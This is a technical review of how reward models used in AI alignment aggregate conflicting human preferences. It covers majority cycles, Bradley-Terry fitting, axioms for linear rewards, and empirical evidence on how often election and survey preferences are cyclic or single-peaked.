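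On a dataset with four simulated user types, VPL with the smaller of two language models predicted 57.0% of choices correctly, while an ordinary reward model shared by all users predicted 57.1%. None of VPL's latent dimensions varied meaningfully between users. This happened at all three settings of β, including 0.0000003, so too strong a pull towards the normal population is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy feedback made the latent vectors unstable and that the decoder could predict well enough from the text alone.

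Their replacement reached 61.6% on the same test. It trains the encoder to give opposite users mirrored vectors, then passes each vector through a transformation that can produce non-normal distributions. Without that transformation, perfect mirroring would make every vote a tie among artificial users drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, because every user who preferred x would have an equally common opposite who preferred y. Real users need not have such opposites, so a majority of them could still prefer x or y.

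Other successors drop the single normal distribution for all users. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which keeps each user's comparisons on their own device, replaces it with a weighted mixture of other users' distributions. It also pulls users towards separate prototypes and uses a balanced clustering step to keep the groups about equal in size. The result resembles the three-group population more than a symmetric one. But in the paper's formula, the user's vector adjusts the choice between the first and second response shown, regardless of content. It can tilt a user towards a position on the screen, which is not a preference between responses, so the theorem does not apply.

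Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) return to linear scores in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. Their system, P3L, finds the main directions in which the preferred options differ from the rejected ones, keeps each direction and its opposite, and uses a new user's answers to mix them. Its scores therefore meet the theorem's linearity condition, but it assumes no particular distribution of users, so a cycle in the population can remain. They also observed VPL's collapse in simulated control tasks with large state spaces and long horizons.

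| Model | Scores linear in the user's numbers? | Assumed population | Cycles ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear scores with normal weights | Yes | Normal | Yes |
| VPL | No | Normal, as a penalty | No, unless it collapses |
| Kim and Kim's replacement | No | Normal, as a penalty after a transformation | No |
| P3L | Yes | None | Only if users happen to be suitably distributed |

VPL's normal assumption therefore does not explain smooth aggregation in that model. The theorem applies only to simpler models, and only when the developer computes majorities from the assumed normal population. A penalty that favours a normal population is not enough, because the fitted weights can still form three groups when there is plenty of data per user.

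### Whether real users are roughly symmetric

Symmetry is a somewhat plausible assumption about people. A user's liking for brevity, for example, may result from many small, separate influences, and sums of such influences tend towards a bell curve, which is symmetric. Even approximate symmetry would remove most of the difficulty that cycles cause. Let h be the largest share of users that any flat boundary through the central user leaves on one side. By the reasoning behind the 64% rule, a majority larger than h must agree with the central user, so every cycle contains a majority of h or less. If h is 52%, every cycle includes a near tie, and a voting rule that breaks the cycle there overrules only a narrow majority.

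The argument is weaker for values that people acquire together. Religion, party and nationality can shift many preferences at once and so produce separate clusters of people instead of one. Whether these clusters cause cycles depends on how many there are, how large they are and how each ranks the options. These are empirical questions that cannot be settled by assuming a normal prior.

Researchers could test the cone condition proved by McKelvey and colleagues by estimating each user's weights without a normal penalty, choosing a candidate centre, and comparing the numbers of users in opposite cones. Each user would have to supply many comparisons, because errors in the estimated weights are often roughly symmetric and can hide real groups. Errors large enough to widen the apparent spread from 0.25 to 1 would reduce the 65% majorities in the three-group example to 51%. Bose and colleagues'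 PRISM experiment had far too few comparisons per user for this test.

A more direct test would ask the same people to compare all three pairs within many sets of three responses, then count the majorities without fitting any weights. About 200 people would put a true 57% majority two standard errors above a tie. Reaching the same threshold for the 51% majorities of the most overlapping groups would take about 5,000 people.

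## One shared reward: hidden cycles and broken majorities

Most developers pool everyone's comparisons and train one reward model on them, rather than fitting separate weights for each user. The model's scores put the responses to a prompt in a single order, so a majority cycle among the annotators cannot appear in its output. The cycle shows up only as a gap between the choice frequencies in the data and those the model predicts.

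Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. A developer fits a Bradley-Terry model with one free score per response, using the same number of comparisons for each pair.

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 58% |
| B over C | 60% | 48% |
| C over A | 55% | 43% |

The fitted scores rank the responses A, C, B, which contradicts two of the three majorities. The ranking A, B, C would have contradicted only the narrowest. This happens because a Bradley-Terry model with free scores ranks responses by their Borda scores, as Halpern and colleagues explain. Here the Borda score is the average share of annotators who prefer a response to a rival, which is 57.5% for A, 47.5% for C and 45% for B.

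Those averages depend on which rivals are on the list. Suppose the list contains three slightly different wordings of C, and annotators are indifferent among them. B now averages 52.5%, A 51.25% and each version of C 48.75%, so B wins although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but it needs an embedding to measure how similar responses are.

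### Two kinds of misfit

In practice a reward model computes its scores from features of the responses. Dong and colleagues study how the choice of features affects the misfit. They start from the excess loss, which is the model's average training penalty minus the lowest average that any predictor could reach by knowing the pooled frequency for every pair. They prove that it splits exactly into two terms:

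excess loss = average of D(p ‖ p̃) + average of D(p̃ ‖ q).

Here p is the pooled share of choices for the first response in a pair, and q is the share the reward model predicts. p̃ is the average of p over all pairs with the same features, which the model can't tell apart. D(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the extra penalty for predicting q when the true share is p.

The first term is the embedding loss, the information lost when features merge different responses. The second is the agreement cost, which measures how poorly the scores fit the merged frequencies. The split is exact because the model must make the same prediction for all pairs with the same features, so only the average frequency across those pairs affects which prediction fits best.

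Dong and colleagues illustrate this with Condorcet's cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. Each response has two binary features, with A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish A from C, so it merges them. Against B, A gets 2/3 of the votes and C gets 1/3, so the merged response gets 1/2. A also gets 1/2 against C, because the model treats them as the same response. The merged frequencies therefore contain no cycle, and equal scores for all three responses fit them exactly.

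With both features, the model can distinguish all three responses, but no scores can reproduce the frequencies. A's score would have to exceed B's by ln 2, B's would have to exceed C's by ln 2, and C's would have to exceed A's by ln 2, but these three differences must add up to zero. The best fit again gives all three responses the same score.

| Features used | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total per comparison |
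|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The richer features move the misfit from one column to the other but don't change the scores or the total misfit. A developer with only the coarse feature might reasonably blame the misfit on missing information and expect better features to remove it.

### What the bounds assume

Dong and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the excess loss:

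excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) · P.

In this formula, e is the mean squared difference between p and p̃. P is the probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in the merged frequencies with every majority at least ½ + δ, weighted so that lopsided cycles count for less. The factor ℓ is ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). As features become finer, e cannot increase, and a guaranteed minimum for P cannot decrease. They conclude that both the coarsest and the finest representations can be worse than one in between.

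That conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports. The monotonicity results assume nested features, meaning that finer features keep every distinction the coarser ones make. With nested features, a model can still compute any reward it could compute from the coarser ones, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. In the three-response example, the lower bound is 0.037 with one feature and 0.012 with two, but the actual loss is 0.038 in both cases if random draws can pair a response with itself. Comparing lower bounds therefore doesn't show which features fit better.

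The bound also applies only to reward models that are no more confident about any pair than the merged frequencies are. The best fit in the opening example violates this condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild, by putting A over C at 57% when the frequencies allow at most 55%. Even in the most cyclic population possible, the guaranteed minimum for P at δ = 0.1 is positive only if the features reproduce the pooled frequencies to within about 1.5 percentage points (root mean square). The exact split holds without these conditions and is enough to show that coarse features can hide a cycle.

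### Tests on jokes, sushi and chatbots

The experiments used one synthetic population and three real datasets. In the synthetic population, annotators' utilities combined a common ranking, a cyclic part that varied by annotator type, and noise. The real datasets were Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues), with features from pretrained sentence encoders. At each level of detail, Dong and colleagues gave every group of indistinguishable items a single score and measured both terms.

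As the features became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, as the theory suggests. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. With nested features and a free score for each group, the trade-off itself cannot produce this minimum, so it must come from incomplete optimisation or features that were not nested. The experiments also covered direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In those experiments, the language model was kept fixed instead of being refitted at each level, which could also make the total rise.

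The agreement cost can be positive even when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. The majority ranking is ABC, but scores that fit the first two figures predict 69% for the third, so no scores fit all three. Pooling people with different utilities can easily have this effect. The rising cost on Jester and Sushi therefore doesn't show that majority preferences over jokes or sushi are cyclic, though Dong and colleagues cite a theorem that cycles become nearly certain as a pool of annotators grows. They also measured misfit on the full datasets, so their results don't show how well the models would predict new comparisons.

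Training the features and the reward together is not guaranteed to find a good balance. Dong and colleagues analysed a process that alternates between fitting a reward and making high-scoring responses more common. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next, and the process can settle only when all remaining responses have the same reward. In a synthetic run of ten rounds, the total loss rose. Standard training is more constrained than this process because it penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point.

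### When a linear reward overrules everyone

Imposed structure can also make aggregation worse, to the point of reversing a preference that every annotator shares. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, introduced a model called linear social choice. Each response has a known feature vector, and each voter ranks responses by the dot product of that vector with a private weight vector. The aggregation rule must return one weight vector for the whole group. They ask two things of it:

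- Arrow's unanimity condition (they call it Pareto optimality), applied to the shared reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority relation is a ranking, and some weight vector produces that ranking, the rule must return it.

They prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, can violate both, even if the training data contain every voter's complete ranking.

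An example with four responses and two features, length and accuracy, shows how. Both features are measured relative to response B. Users 1 and 2 value length and accuracy equally (weights 1, 1). User 3 values accuracy just as much but prefers shorter answers (weights −1, 1). All three users compare every pair of responses, and the last column gives the scores from the linear reward that minimizes Bradley-Terry loss.

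| Response | Length, accuracy | Score for users 1 and 2 | Score for user 3 | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | 6 | −2 | 0.57 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−4, 2) | −2 | 6 | −0.47 |
| D | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.008 |

All three users prefer D to B, but the shared reward ranks B above D. Its full ranking is ABDC, while the majority ranking is ADBC, which the weights (1, 1) would produce.

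The trained weights are about 0.130 for length and 0.026 for accuracy. A and C are both more accurate than B, but two thirds of the users prefer A to B and only one third prefer C to B, so these comparisons nearly cancel out as evidence about accuracy. The comparison of D with B does show that everyone values accuracy, but the two responses are so similar that the predicted probability of choosing either one stays close to 50% for any reasonable weights. Getting this pair right would increase the penalty on other pairs by more than it reduced the penalty on this one.

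Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the size of the model's weights to a limited budget. If users never disagreed, training could enlarge the weights until the model ranked every pair correctly. Disagreement penalises large weights, and comparisons between very different responses then have the most influence on how the model uses its limited weights.

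Reversing D and B does little harm by itself, because they are almost the same. But the same weights can produce much larger errors on responses outside the training data. For example, an answer at (−4, 15) is shorter than B and far more accurate. Users 1 and 2 would score it at 11 and user 3 at 19, against 0 for B, yet the shared reward gives it −0.12. A language model trained on this reward would learn to weight length almost five times as heavily as accuracy.

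If each response had its own unrestricted score, the Bradley-Terry model would rank D above B, because such scores follow the Borda count, which respects unanimity. It would also tie A with D and B with C, so it would still miss the majority ranking. The linear restriction therefore causes the model to violate unanimity, but the model can contradict majorities even without that restriction.

Sometimes no linear reward can express the majority ranking. In another example from Ge and colleagues, three users each rank a different specialist response first, at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), and all rank a compromise at (¼, ¼, ¼) second. The other three responses are the specialists' opposites, at (−1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, −1). The compromise beats each specialist by two votes to one and each opposite unanimously, so it is the Condorcet winner. But a linear reward gives it a quarter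 of the sum of the three weights, which is at most three quarters of the largest absolute weight. One of the specialists or opposites scores that largest absolute weight, so the compromise can never come first.

### Choosing a different rule

Developers often replace the votes on each pair with the majority's preference before training. Ge and colleagues show that this restores majority consistency for linear rewards, but that every linear rule that uses only the majority relation can violate unanimity. Their proof uses a larger version of the compromise example, in which any linear reward must put some other response above the compromise. Whichever response that is, the same majority relation could have come from voters who all preferred the compromise to it, and the rule would still rank that response higher.

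Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, also uses unanimous preferences. A response's Copeland score is the number of others it beats in majority votes. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that a linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the highest Copeland score. In the four-response example the scores are 3 for A, 2 for D, 1 for B and 0 for C, so the rule returns ADBC. It satisfies both requirements, and applying it means solving a modest number of linear programs, which are optimisation problems that standard software handles quickly.

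The guarantee covers only the listed responses. The weights (1, 0.6) also produce ADBC, but under them a change of −1 in length and +1.5 in accuracy lowers the reward, even though all three users would welcome it. The rule also assumes that each voter's own ranking is linear in the features. If it isn't, there may be no linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, in which case the rule has no reward to return.

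### Richer models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model does not fully solve the problem. Both requirements can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and unanimity can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, given suitable limits on their parameters. Two features and three voters are enough for each failure.

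The proofs show that for each model size some dataset causes a failure, but not how often real data would. The examples become more elaborate as the model becomes more flexible. The construction for polynomials of degree k uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree ten. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers.

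Large groups of annotators are unlikely to be unanimous, as Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge, so one could object that failures under unanimity hardly matter. They apply the model instead to training guided by a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and treat each principle as a voter. One response will then quite often be better than another on all three, and a reward model that scores the better response lower has a serious fault.

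The paper's positive result concerns the comparisons used for training. Each comparison has a direction in feature space, from one response to the other, and a length. If the directions are spread evenly and all lengths are equal, the best linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about responses that nobody compared. With such data, a voter's share of the loss depends only on the size of the shared weight vector and its angle to the voter's own vector. If the shared vector reversed a unanimous preference, turning it towards the direction everyone prefers would reduce its angle to every voter's vector and lower the loss, so the original vector was not the best.

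Developers can equalise lengths by rescaling the feature differences before training. In the four-response example, this changes the trained weights to about (0.68, 1.46), and D moves above B. But C also moves above B, although two of the three users prefer B to C. Spreading the directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training on evenly spread directions can still break unanimity if the lengths are unequal.

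Majority consistency can fail even with ideal data. The researchers doubt that it is always desirable. If 51% of voters have one weight vector and 49% have another, majority consistency requires the shared reward to follow the first group completely, and a shift of two percentage points would require it to follow the second group completely. An intermediate reward might serve both groups better.

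### The price of imposing the requirements

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) take the features and comparisons as given and measure how far a linear reward is from meeting the requirements. They also point out that the published proof of Ge and colleagues' first theorem contains a wrong value, but correcting it doesn't change the result.

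Their method gives each response its own bonus or penalty, called slack, on top of its linear score. A linear program finds the smallest total slack for which every unanimous and majority preference holds by a chosen margin. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, the method first drops enough of them to break it, while keeping all the unanimous ones.

Slack is available only for responses in the training data, so a deployed model must rely on the linear part. A second program therefore also penalises the linear part for preferences it gets wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues tested both programs on data in which groups of five people had each ranked four AI-written statements about a political question. They used 500 questions, 2,000 statements and 768 features.

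| Linear reward from | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry training | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| First program | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Second program | 0.44% | 1.72% |

These large improvements suggest that the usual loss reverses many majorities that a linear reward could have respected. However, the figures come from the same rankings that the programs used for fitting, and a model with 768 adjustable weights could fit many of them without learning anything that carries over to new questions. The figures also leave out any majority preferences that the method dropped to break cycles.

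The slack is hard to interpret without a benchmark because it shrinks with the chosen margin. The first program needed a total slack of 0.002 at a margin of 0.00001. A reward that ignored the features could satisfy all the constraints with a total of at most 0.02, because ordering four statements takes at most four margins' worth of slack per question. Using the features reduces the slack by about 90% relative to that benchmark. A positive total does not prove that no linear reward can meet the requirements, because one might meet them by a smaller margin.

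### What true linear structure is worth

When people's utilities really are linear in a few features, that structure can greatly limit how much welfare a voting rule loses by ignoring how strongly people feel. Suppose 51 people get 0.51 from option A and 0.49 from option B, while 49 people get 0 from A and 1 from B. The majority chooses A, for a total utility of about 26, but B would have given about 74, or 2.8 times as much. Distortion is the largest such ratio over all utilities that fit the reported rankings.

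Without further assumptions, distortion can grow with the number of options, which is discouraging for a system that chooses among a vast range of answers. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) prove that when utilities are linear, distortion has bounds that depend only on the number of features, not on the number of options or voters. They also give efficient algorithms that find the choice with the lowest distortion for a given set of votes, and compare these algorithms with standard voting rules on recommendation data and opinion surveys.

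A short argument shows why such a bound is possible. Suppose utilities are never negative and each response has d features. Choose the d responses whose feature vectors enclose the largest volume. Every other response's vector is then a sum of these d vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Because utilities are linear in the features, no response can have a higher total utility than those d responses combined. Picking one of the d at random therefore yields, on average, at least 1/d of the best possible total. With eight features that is one eighth, regardless of the number of responses.

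This procedure uses no votes, so its guarantee holds however much people disagree. But the guarantee depends on the embedding containing everything people care about. If the features omit a quality that some users care about, the best response for those users may be arbitrarily many times as valuable to them as the one the procedure picks.

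## How often real preferences are one-dimensional or cyclic

A reward model's inability to express majority cycles matters only if people's preferences contain such cycles. Most of the evidence on how often they do comes from elections and surveys. Real preference profiles are almost never exactly single-peaked or single-crossing, but majority cycles are still rare in large groups.

Single-peaked preferences and cycles were both rare in elections that Nicholas Mattei built from Netflix ratings of three or four films, keeping only those with more than 350 voters. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) reports that just 0.03% of these elections were single-peaked. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) gives Mattei's figures for cycles among three films as 0.041%, 0.044% and 0.056% in three separate samples. Nearly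 all of these elections therefore had a consistent majority without the single-peaked structure that guarantees one.

### What random rankings predict

The usual benchmark is impartial culture, under which all rankings are equally likely. With three alternatives, the chance of having no Condorcet winner is 5.6% for three voters and approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows.

The limit can be derived by scoring each voter +1 if they rank A above B and −1 if they rank A below B, then scoring A against C the same way. The two scores agree when A comes first or last, which has probability 2/3, and differ when A comes in the middle, so their correlation is 1/3. With many voters, A's margins over B and C are approximately normal with the same correlation, and both are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or 30.4%. Each of the three alternatives has this chance of being the Condorcet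 winner, so one exists with probability 91.2%.

The chance of having no Condorcet winner rises quickly with more alternatives, as simulations with 25 random voters show.

| Alternatives | Chance of no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4% |
| 4 | 16.6% |
| 5 | 24.2% |
| 7 | 35.7% |
| 10 | 47.5% |

Voters who rank at random are even less likely to produce a single-peaked profile. In *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, Lackner and Lackner (2015) prove an upper bound showing that such profiles are very unlikely under impartial culture.

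Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI responses. If at least three labelers each rank n responses at random, they prove that the probability of at least one majority cycle is no less than

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability of a cycle therefore approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Three labelers are necessary because, with two, a strict majority needs both of them, and two people who each hold a ranking cannot agree on a circle. The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks like 1/√n with three labelers, so four times as many responses halve it, and nearly like 1/n with a large odd number of labelers.

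They extend both results to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and a labeler builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The extended results require the weights to stay between two fixed bounds, and their constants may now depend on the number of labelers.

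Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models are fundamentally unable to capture human preferences in full is stronger than the Luce model supports. In that model, a labeler ranks X above Y with probability equal to X's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a single reward model represents the whole population perfectly. If no two weights are equal, the population's majority preferences form a ranking. The cycles come from sampling only a few labelers. For three responses with weights 4, 2 and 1, three labelers produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, and 101 labelers do so less than 0.1% of the time.

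The theorem is still relevant to AI training, because developers often have few labelers and many responses. But it applies to small panels, so it cannot show that large populations have cyclic values.

### Tests for one-dimensional structure

Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger (2015) state in *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* that real elections are almost never single-peaked or single-crossing. They attribute this to "maverick" voters, whose preferences depend on something other than the main line of disagreement, such as religion or race. A single maverick can be enough to break either condition, so exact tests are very strict in a large electorate.

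A fairer test is to count how many voters one would have to remove to make the rest single-peaked. Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier did this in 2013 for two sets of ballots from the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and over 10,000 votes. Boehmer and Schaar report that the answer was more than 95% of the voters in both sets. Sui and colleagues also found that fitting every voter to at least one left-to-right order of the candidates would take more than 36 orders in one set and more than 263 in the other.

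The Irish ballots came much closer to a two-dimensional version of single-peakedness, which suggests that the voters' disagreements were far from random. However, that version does not rule out majority cycles, and it becomes easy to satisfy as dimensions are added. Elkind and colleagues prove, for one variant of the definition, that every profile with up to four alternatives fits in two dimensions and every profile with up to 16 fits in three, so three dimensions would have been enough for any nine-candidate election under that variant.

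Boehmer and Schaar report that Regenwetter and colleagues similarly found no evidence of restricted domains in five-candidate elections for president of the American Psychological Association. PrefLib, the main public source of data for such tests, held 701 elections from 36 datasets when Boehmer and Schaar wrote. Only 165 of those elections had ten or more candidates and not too many ties, which is partly why evidence on long lists is scarce.

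Boehmer and Schaar collected 7,582 elections from sports results, music charts and other rankings. For their main analysis, they drew 500 elections, each with 15 candidates and 30 voters, from each of 12 datasets. Only 1.3% were single-peaked and 2.3% single-crossing. In about half the elections, they had to delete around ten of the 15 candidates, or more than 20 of the 30 voters, to make the preferences single-peaked.

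Nearly all of the 79 single-peaked elections are single-peaked because the voters hardly disagree, not because they disagree along a line. Of these elections, 77 came from weekly rankings of fighters in the Ultimate Fighting Championship, where each "voter" is one week's ranking. These rankings change so slowly that, in an average election, all 30 voters agreed on 89% of pairs. Almost any voting rule would work well on profiles like these.

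Real preferences could still have weaker structure. Boehmer and Schaar found that Sen's condition, which excludes only Condorcet's circular pattern, held fairly often in their data. Bredereck and colleagues list it among the conditions that real elections almost never meet. The number of voters may explain the difference, since 30 voters are much less likely than 10,000 to include all three rankings of a circular pattern.

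### Counts of majority cycles

Early counts of cycles were small and hard to interpret. Van Deemen's 2014 review covered 265 elections, large and small, and found 25 cycles, or 9.4%. That is close to the rate expected if voters ranked three alternatives at random, but it is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about a cycle than about its absence. Van Deemen concluded that the question was still unsettled.

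Some of the early evidence also depended on a model. Regenwetter and Grofman (1998), in *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners*, studied ten elections in which voters marked the candidates they approved of instead of ranking them. Their method for inferring possible rankings from these ballots was suitable for seven of the elections, and in six of those the majority relation was a ranking. This is encouraging, but inferred rankings can reflect the assumptions of the method that produced them, as a fitted reward model can.

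Ranked-choice elections avoid that problem because voters write down their rankings. Todd and Volić (2026, *BallotRank*) checked 1,936 such elections in the United States, Scotland and Australia and found a Condorcet winner in all but 16. The two American exceptions were very close. For example, in a 2021 Minneapolis council race with about 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon head-to-head by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters had switched from preferring Worlobah to preferring Arab, there would have been no cycle.

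Surveys let researchers study countries that do not use ranked ballots. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used ratings of parties and candidates from 253 elections in 59 countries, with about 1,730 respondents per election. They converted each person's ratings into a ranking and found only one election in which a cycle left no Condorcet winner, the 2011 presidential election in Peru. The cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Song applied a similar method to every group of three politicians in 1,022 surveys in which Germans rated politicians between 1977 and 2019.

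| Data | Number examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections (Todd and Volić) | 538 | 2 without a Condorcet winner |
| Scottish council elections (Todd and Volić) | 1,070 | 14 without a Condorcet winner |
| Australian elections (Todd and Volić) | 328 | all had a Condorcet winner |
| National election surveys (Barbaro and Kurella) | 253 | 1 without a Condorcet winner |
| Groups of three parties or candidates in those surveys | 8,099 | 5 cyclic (0.06%) |
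| Groups of three German politicians (Song) | 181,579 | 206 cyclic (0.11%), counting partial cycles with ties |
| Small internet polls (Todd and Volić) | 22,309 | 26.4% without a Condorcet winner |

The last row, which differs greatly from the others, comes from a free website where anyone can set up a ranked poll. The polls that had a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, compared with thousands of ballots in a typical public election. Cycles seem to be much more common in small polls. Andrew Myers, who runs the site, analysed 10,354 of its nonpolitical polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least ten votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Ties also raise the figure in the table, because a poll in which two options tie for the lead has no Condorcet winner even if it has no cycle.

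A small group's majority preferences can be cyclic even when the wider population's are not. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, therefore distinguish a sample's majority preferences from those of its population and ask how often the sample misrepresents the population. If 33 colleagues are choosing a restaurant, they may be the whole population of interest, so a cycle in their preferences is real. If 33 annotators stand in for a million users, a cycle may only reflect which annotators took part.

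### Why cycles are rare without exact structure

Approximate structure can make cycles unlikely without making them impossible. Let t be the share of voters whose rankings do not fit the best available left-to-right order. The voters who do fit cannot form a cycle among themselves, so for any cycle in the full electorate, at least one of its majorities has the support of no more than half of them. Even if all the other voters join that side, its total is at most

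(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2.

If 2% of voters don't fit the line, every cycle must include a majority of 51% or less. For example, a cycle occurs when 49 people rank the alternatives ABC, 49 rank them BCA and two rank them CAB. Only the last two people don't fit the line ABC, but A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 98 to 2, and C beats A by 51 to 49. This requires the two large groups to be almost exactly equal in size, which is rare in a big electorate.

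The share of voters whose rankings fit a line should be judged against the minimum share that must fit. With three alternatives, each ranking fits two of the three possible lines, since it fails only on the line that puts its last choice in the middle. Some line must therefore fit at least two thirds of the voters, whatever their preferences. Barbaro and Kurella report that about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over three leading Dutch parties in 2017, which is only about 13 percentage points above that minimum.

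In their data, respondents tended to rate a party lower the further they stood from it on the left-right scale, and this distance alone accounted for about half of the variation in ratings. They emphasise a higher figure, 83%, but it also counts differences between individuals and between elections. Two underlying dimensions were enough in 34% of elections, and three in another 49%. So most of these electorates were not one-dimensional, but they still had no cycles.

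The Dutch case also shows why several close contests don't necessarily produce a cycle. The centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. Reversing both results while D66 still beat the Greens would create a cycle. But only voters who ranked the Greens above the VVD and the VVD above D66 favored both reversals, and just 50 of the 938 respondents did so. Adding other voters usually makes one result easier to reverse while leaving the other unchanged or making it harder to reverse.

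Some evidence also supports assuming a bell-curve population, which rules out cycles in any number of dimensions. Song describes work by Tideman and Plassmann, who compared several models with actual ballots and survey data and found that a spatial model with normally distributed ideal points fit best. Of a million elections they simulated from the fitted model, each with 1,000 voters, 0.53% had a cycle, and the share fell towards zero as they added voters. Assuming a normal population may therefore be fairly accurate for electorates.

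### Whether discussion creates a common line

John Dryzek and Christian List argued in 2003 that discussion might make preferences single-peaked by creating meta-agreement. For example, if everyone comes to see a budget dispute as a choice between more and less spending, their rankings may fit a single line even if the amounts they favour remain far apart.

List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean tested this idea in 2013 with data from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public answers a survey, reads briefing materials, discusses the issue in small groups with experts on hand, and then answers the survey again. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted one common order, before and after deliberation. This share tended to rise, and it rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated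 more effectively. Participants did not generally come to agree more about which option was best, so the rise wasn't simply a move towards consensus.

Under the bound above, if discussion raised the fitting share from 70% to 80%, the narrowest majority in any cycle could be at most 60% instead of 65%. That would make cycles somewhat less likely but would not exclude them. The smaller rise from 95% to 98% would do more to confine cycles to near ties.

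It's also unclear where the common line comes from. The organisers choose the options and the briefing materials, and if those materials describe the issue as a trade-off between two goals, participants may adopt the organisers' line instead of finding their own. Simply comparing answers before and after the event cannot separate the effects of discussion and reading. The simulations by Rafiee Rad and Roy produced a looser pattern than single-peakedness, which is another reason for caution.

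The result has limited use for AI training because annotators normally work alone when they judge responses. We shouldn't expect their answers to show any order that deliberation creates.

### From elections to AI responses

Cycles are rare in elections because of conditions that AI developers often lack. Elections usually have a handful of candidates and thousands of voters, who all choose from the same list. A language model can write any number of responses to a prompt, and few people ever compare the same ones. To collect 200 judgments on every pair among ten responses, a developer would need 9,000 comparisons for one prompt. At ten comparisons per person, that would take 900 people.

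Longer lists also create more chances for a cycle. A list of m alternatives contains m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 groups of three, any of which may be cyclic. The table applies two fixed rates, 8.8% for random rankings and the 0.11% that Song found for German politicians, to lists of different lengths.

| Alternatives | Groups of three | Expected cyclic groups, random rankings | Expected cyclic groups, Song's rate |
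|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 120 | 11 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 1,140 | 100 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 19,600 | 1,719 | 22 |

At Song's rate, a jury choosing among four candidate answers would almost never encounter a cycle, while a full ranking of fifty responses would contain about 22 cyclic groups on average. Many of these would not harm a system that needs only a winner. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, four elections had a cycle below the Condorcet winner. Cycles matter more for a system that trains on the whole ranking, because those among middling responses also affect the scores it learns.

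The rate of cycles could be higher or lower for AI responses. Politicians have reputations and parties, which give voters a common way to compare them. Several responses from one language model may instead be nearly equal in quality, so that small panels split almost at random, much as in the theorem by Liu and colleagues. But some responses are plainly wrong or rude, and broad agreement about those rules out many possible cycles. Mattei's Netflix data are perhaps the closest comparison, since they cover thousands of items and each user rated only some of them. They suggest a low rate. But users mostly rate films they chose to watch, and the data include only groups of films with more than 350 voters, which favours popular films.

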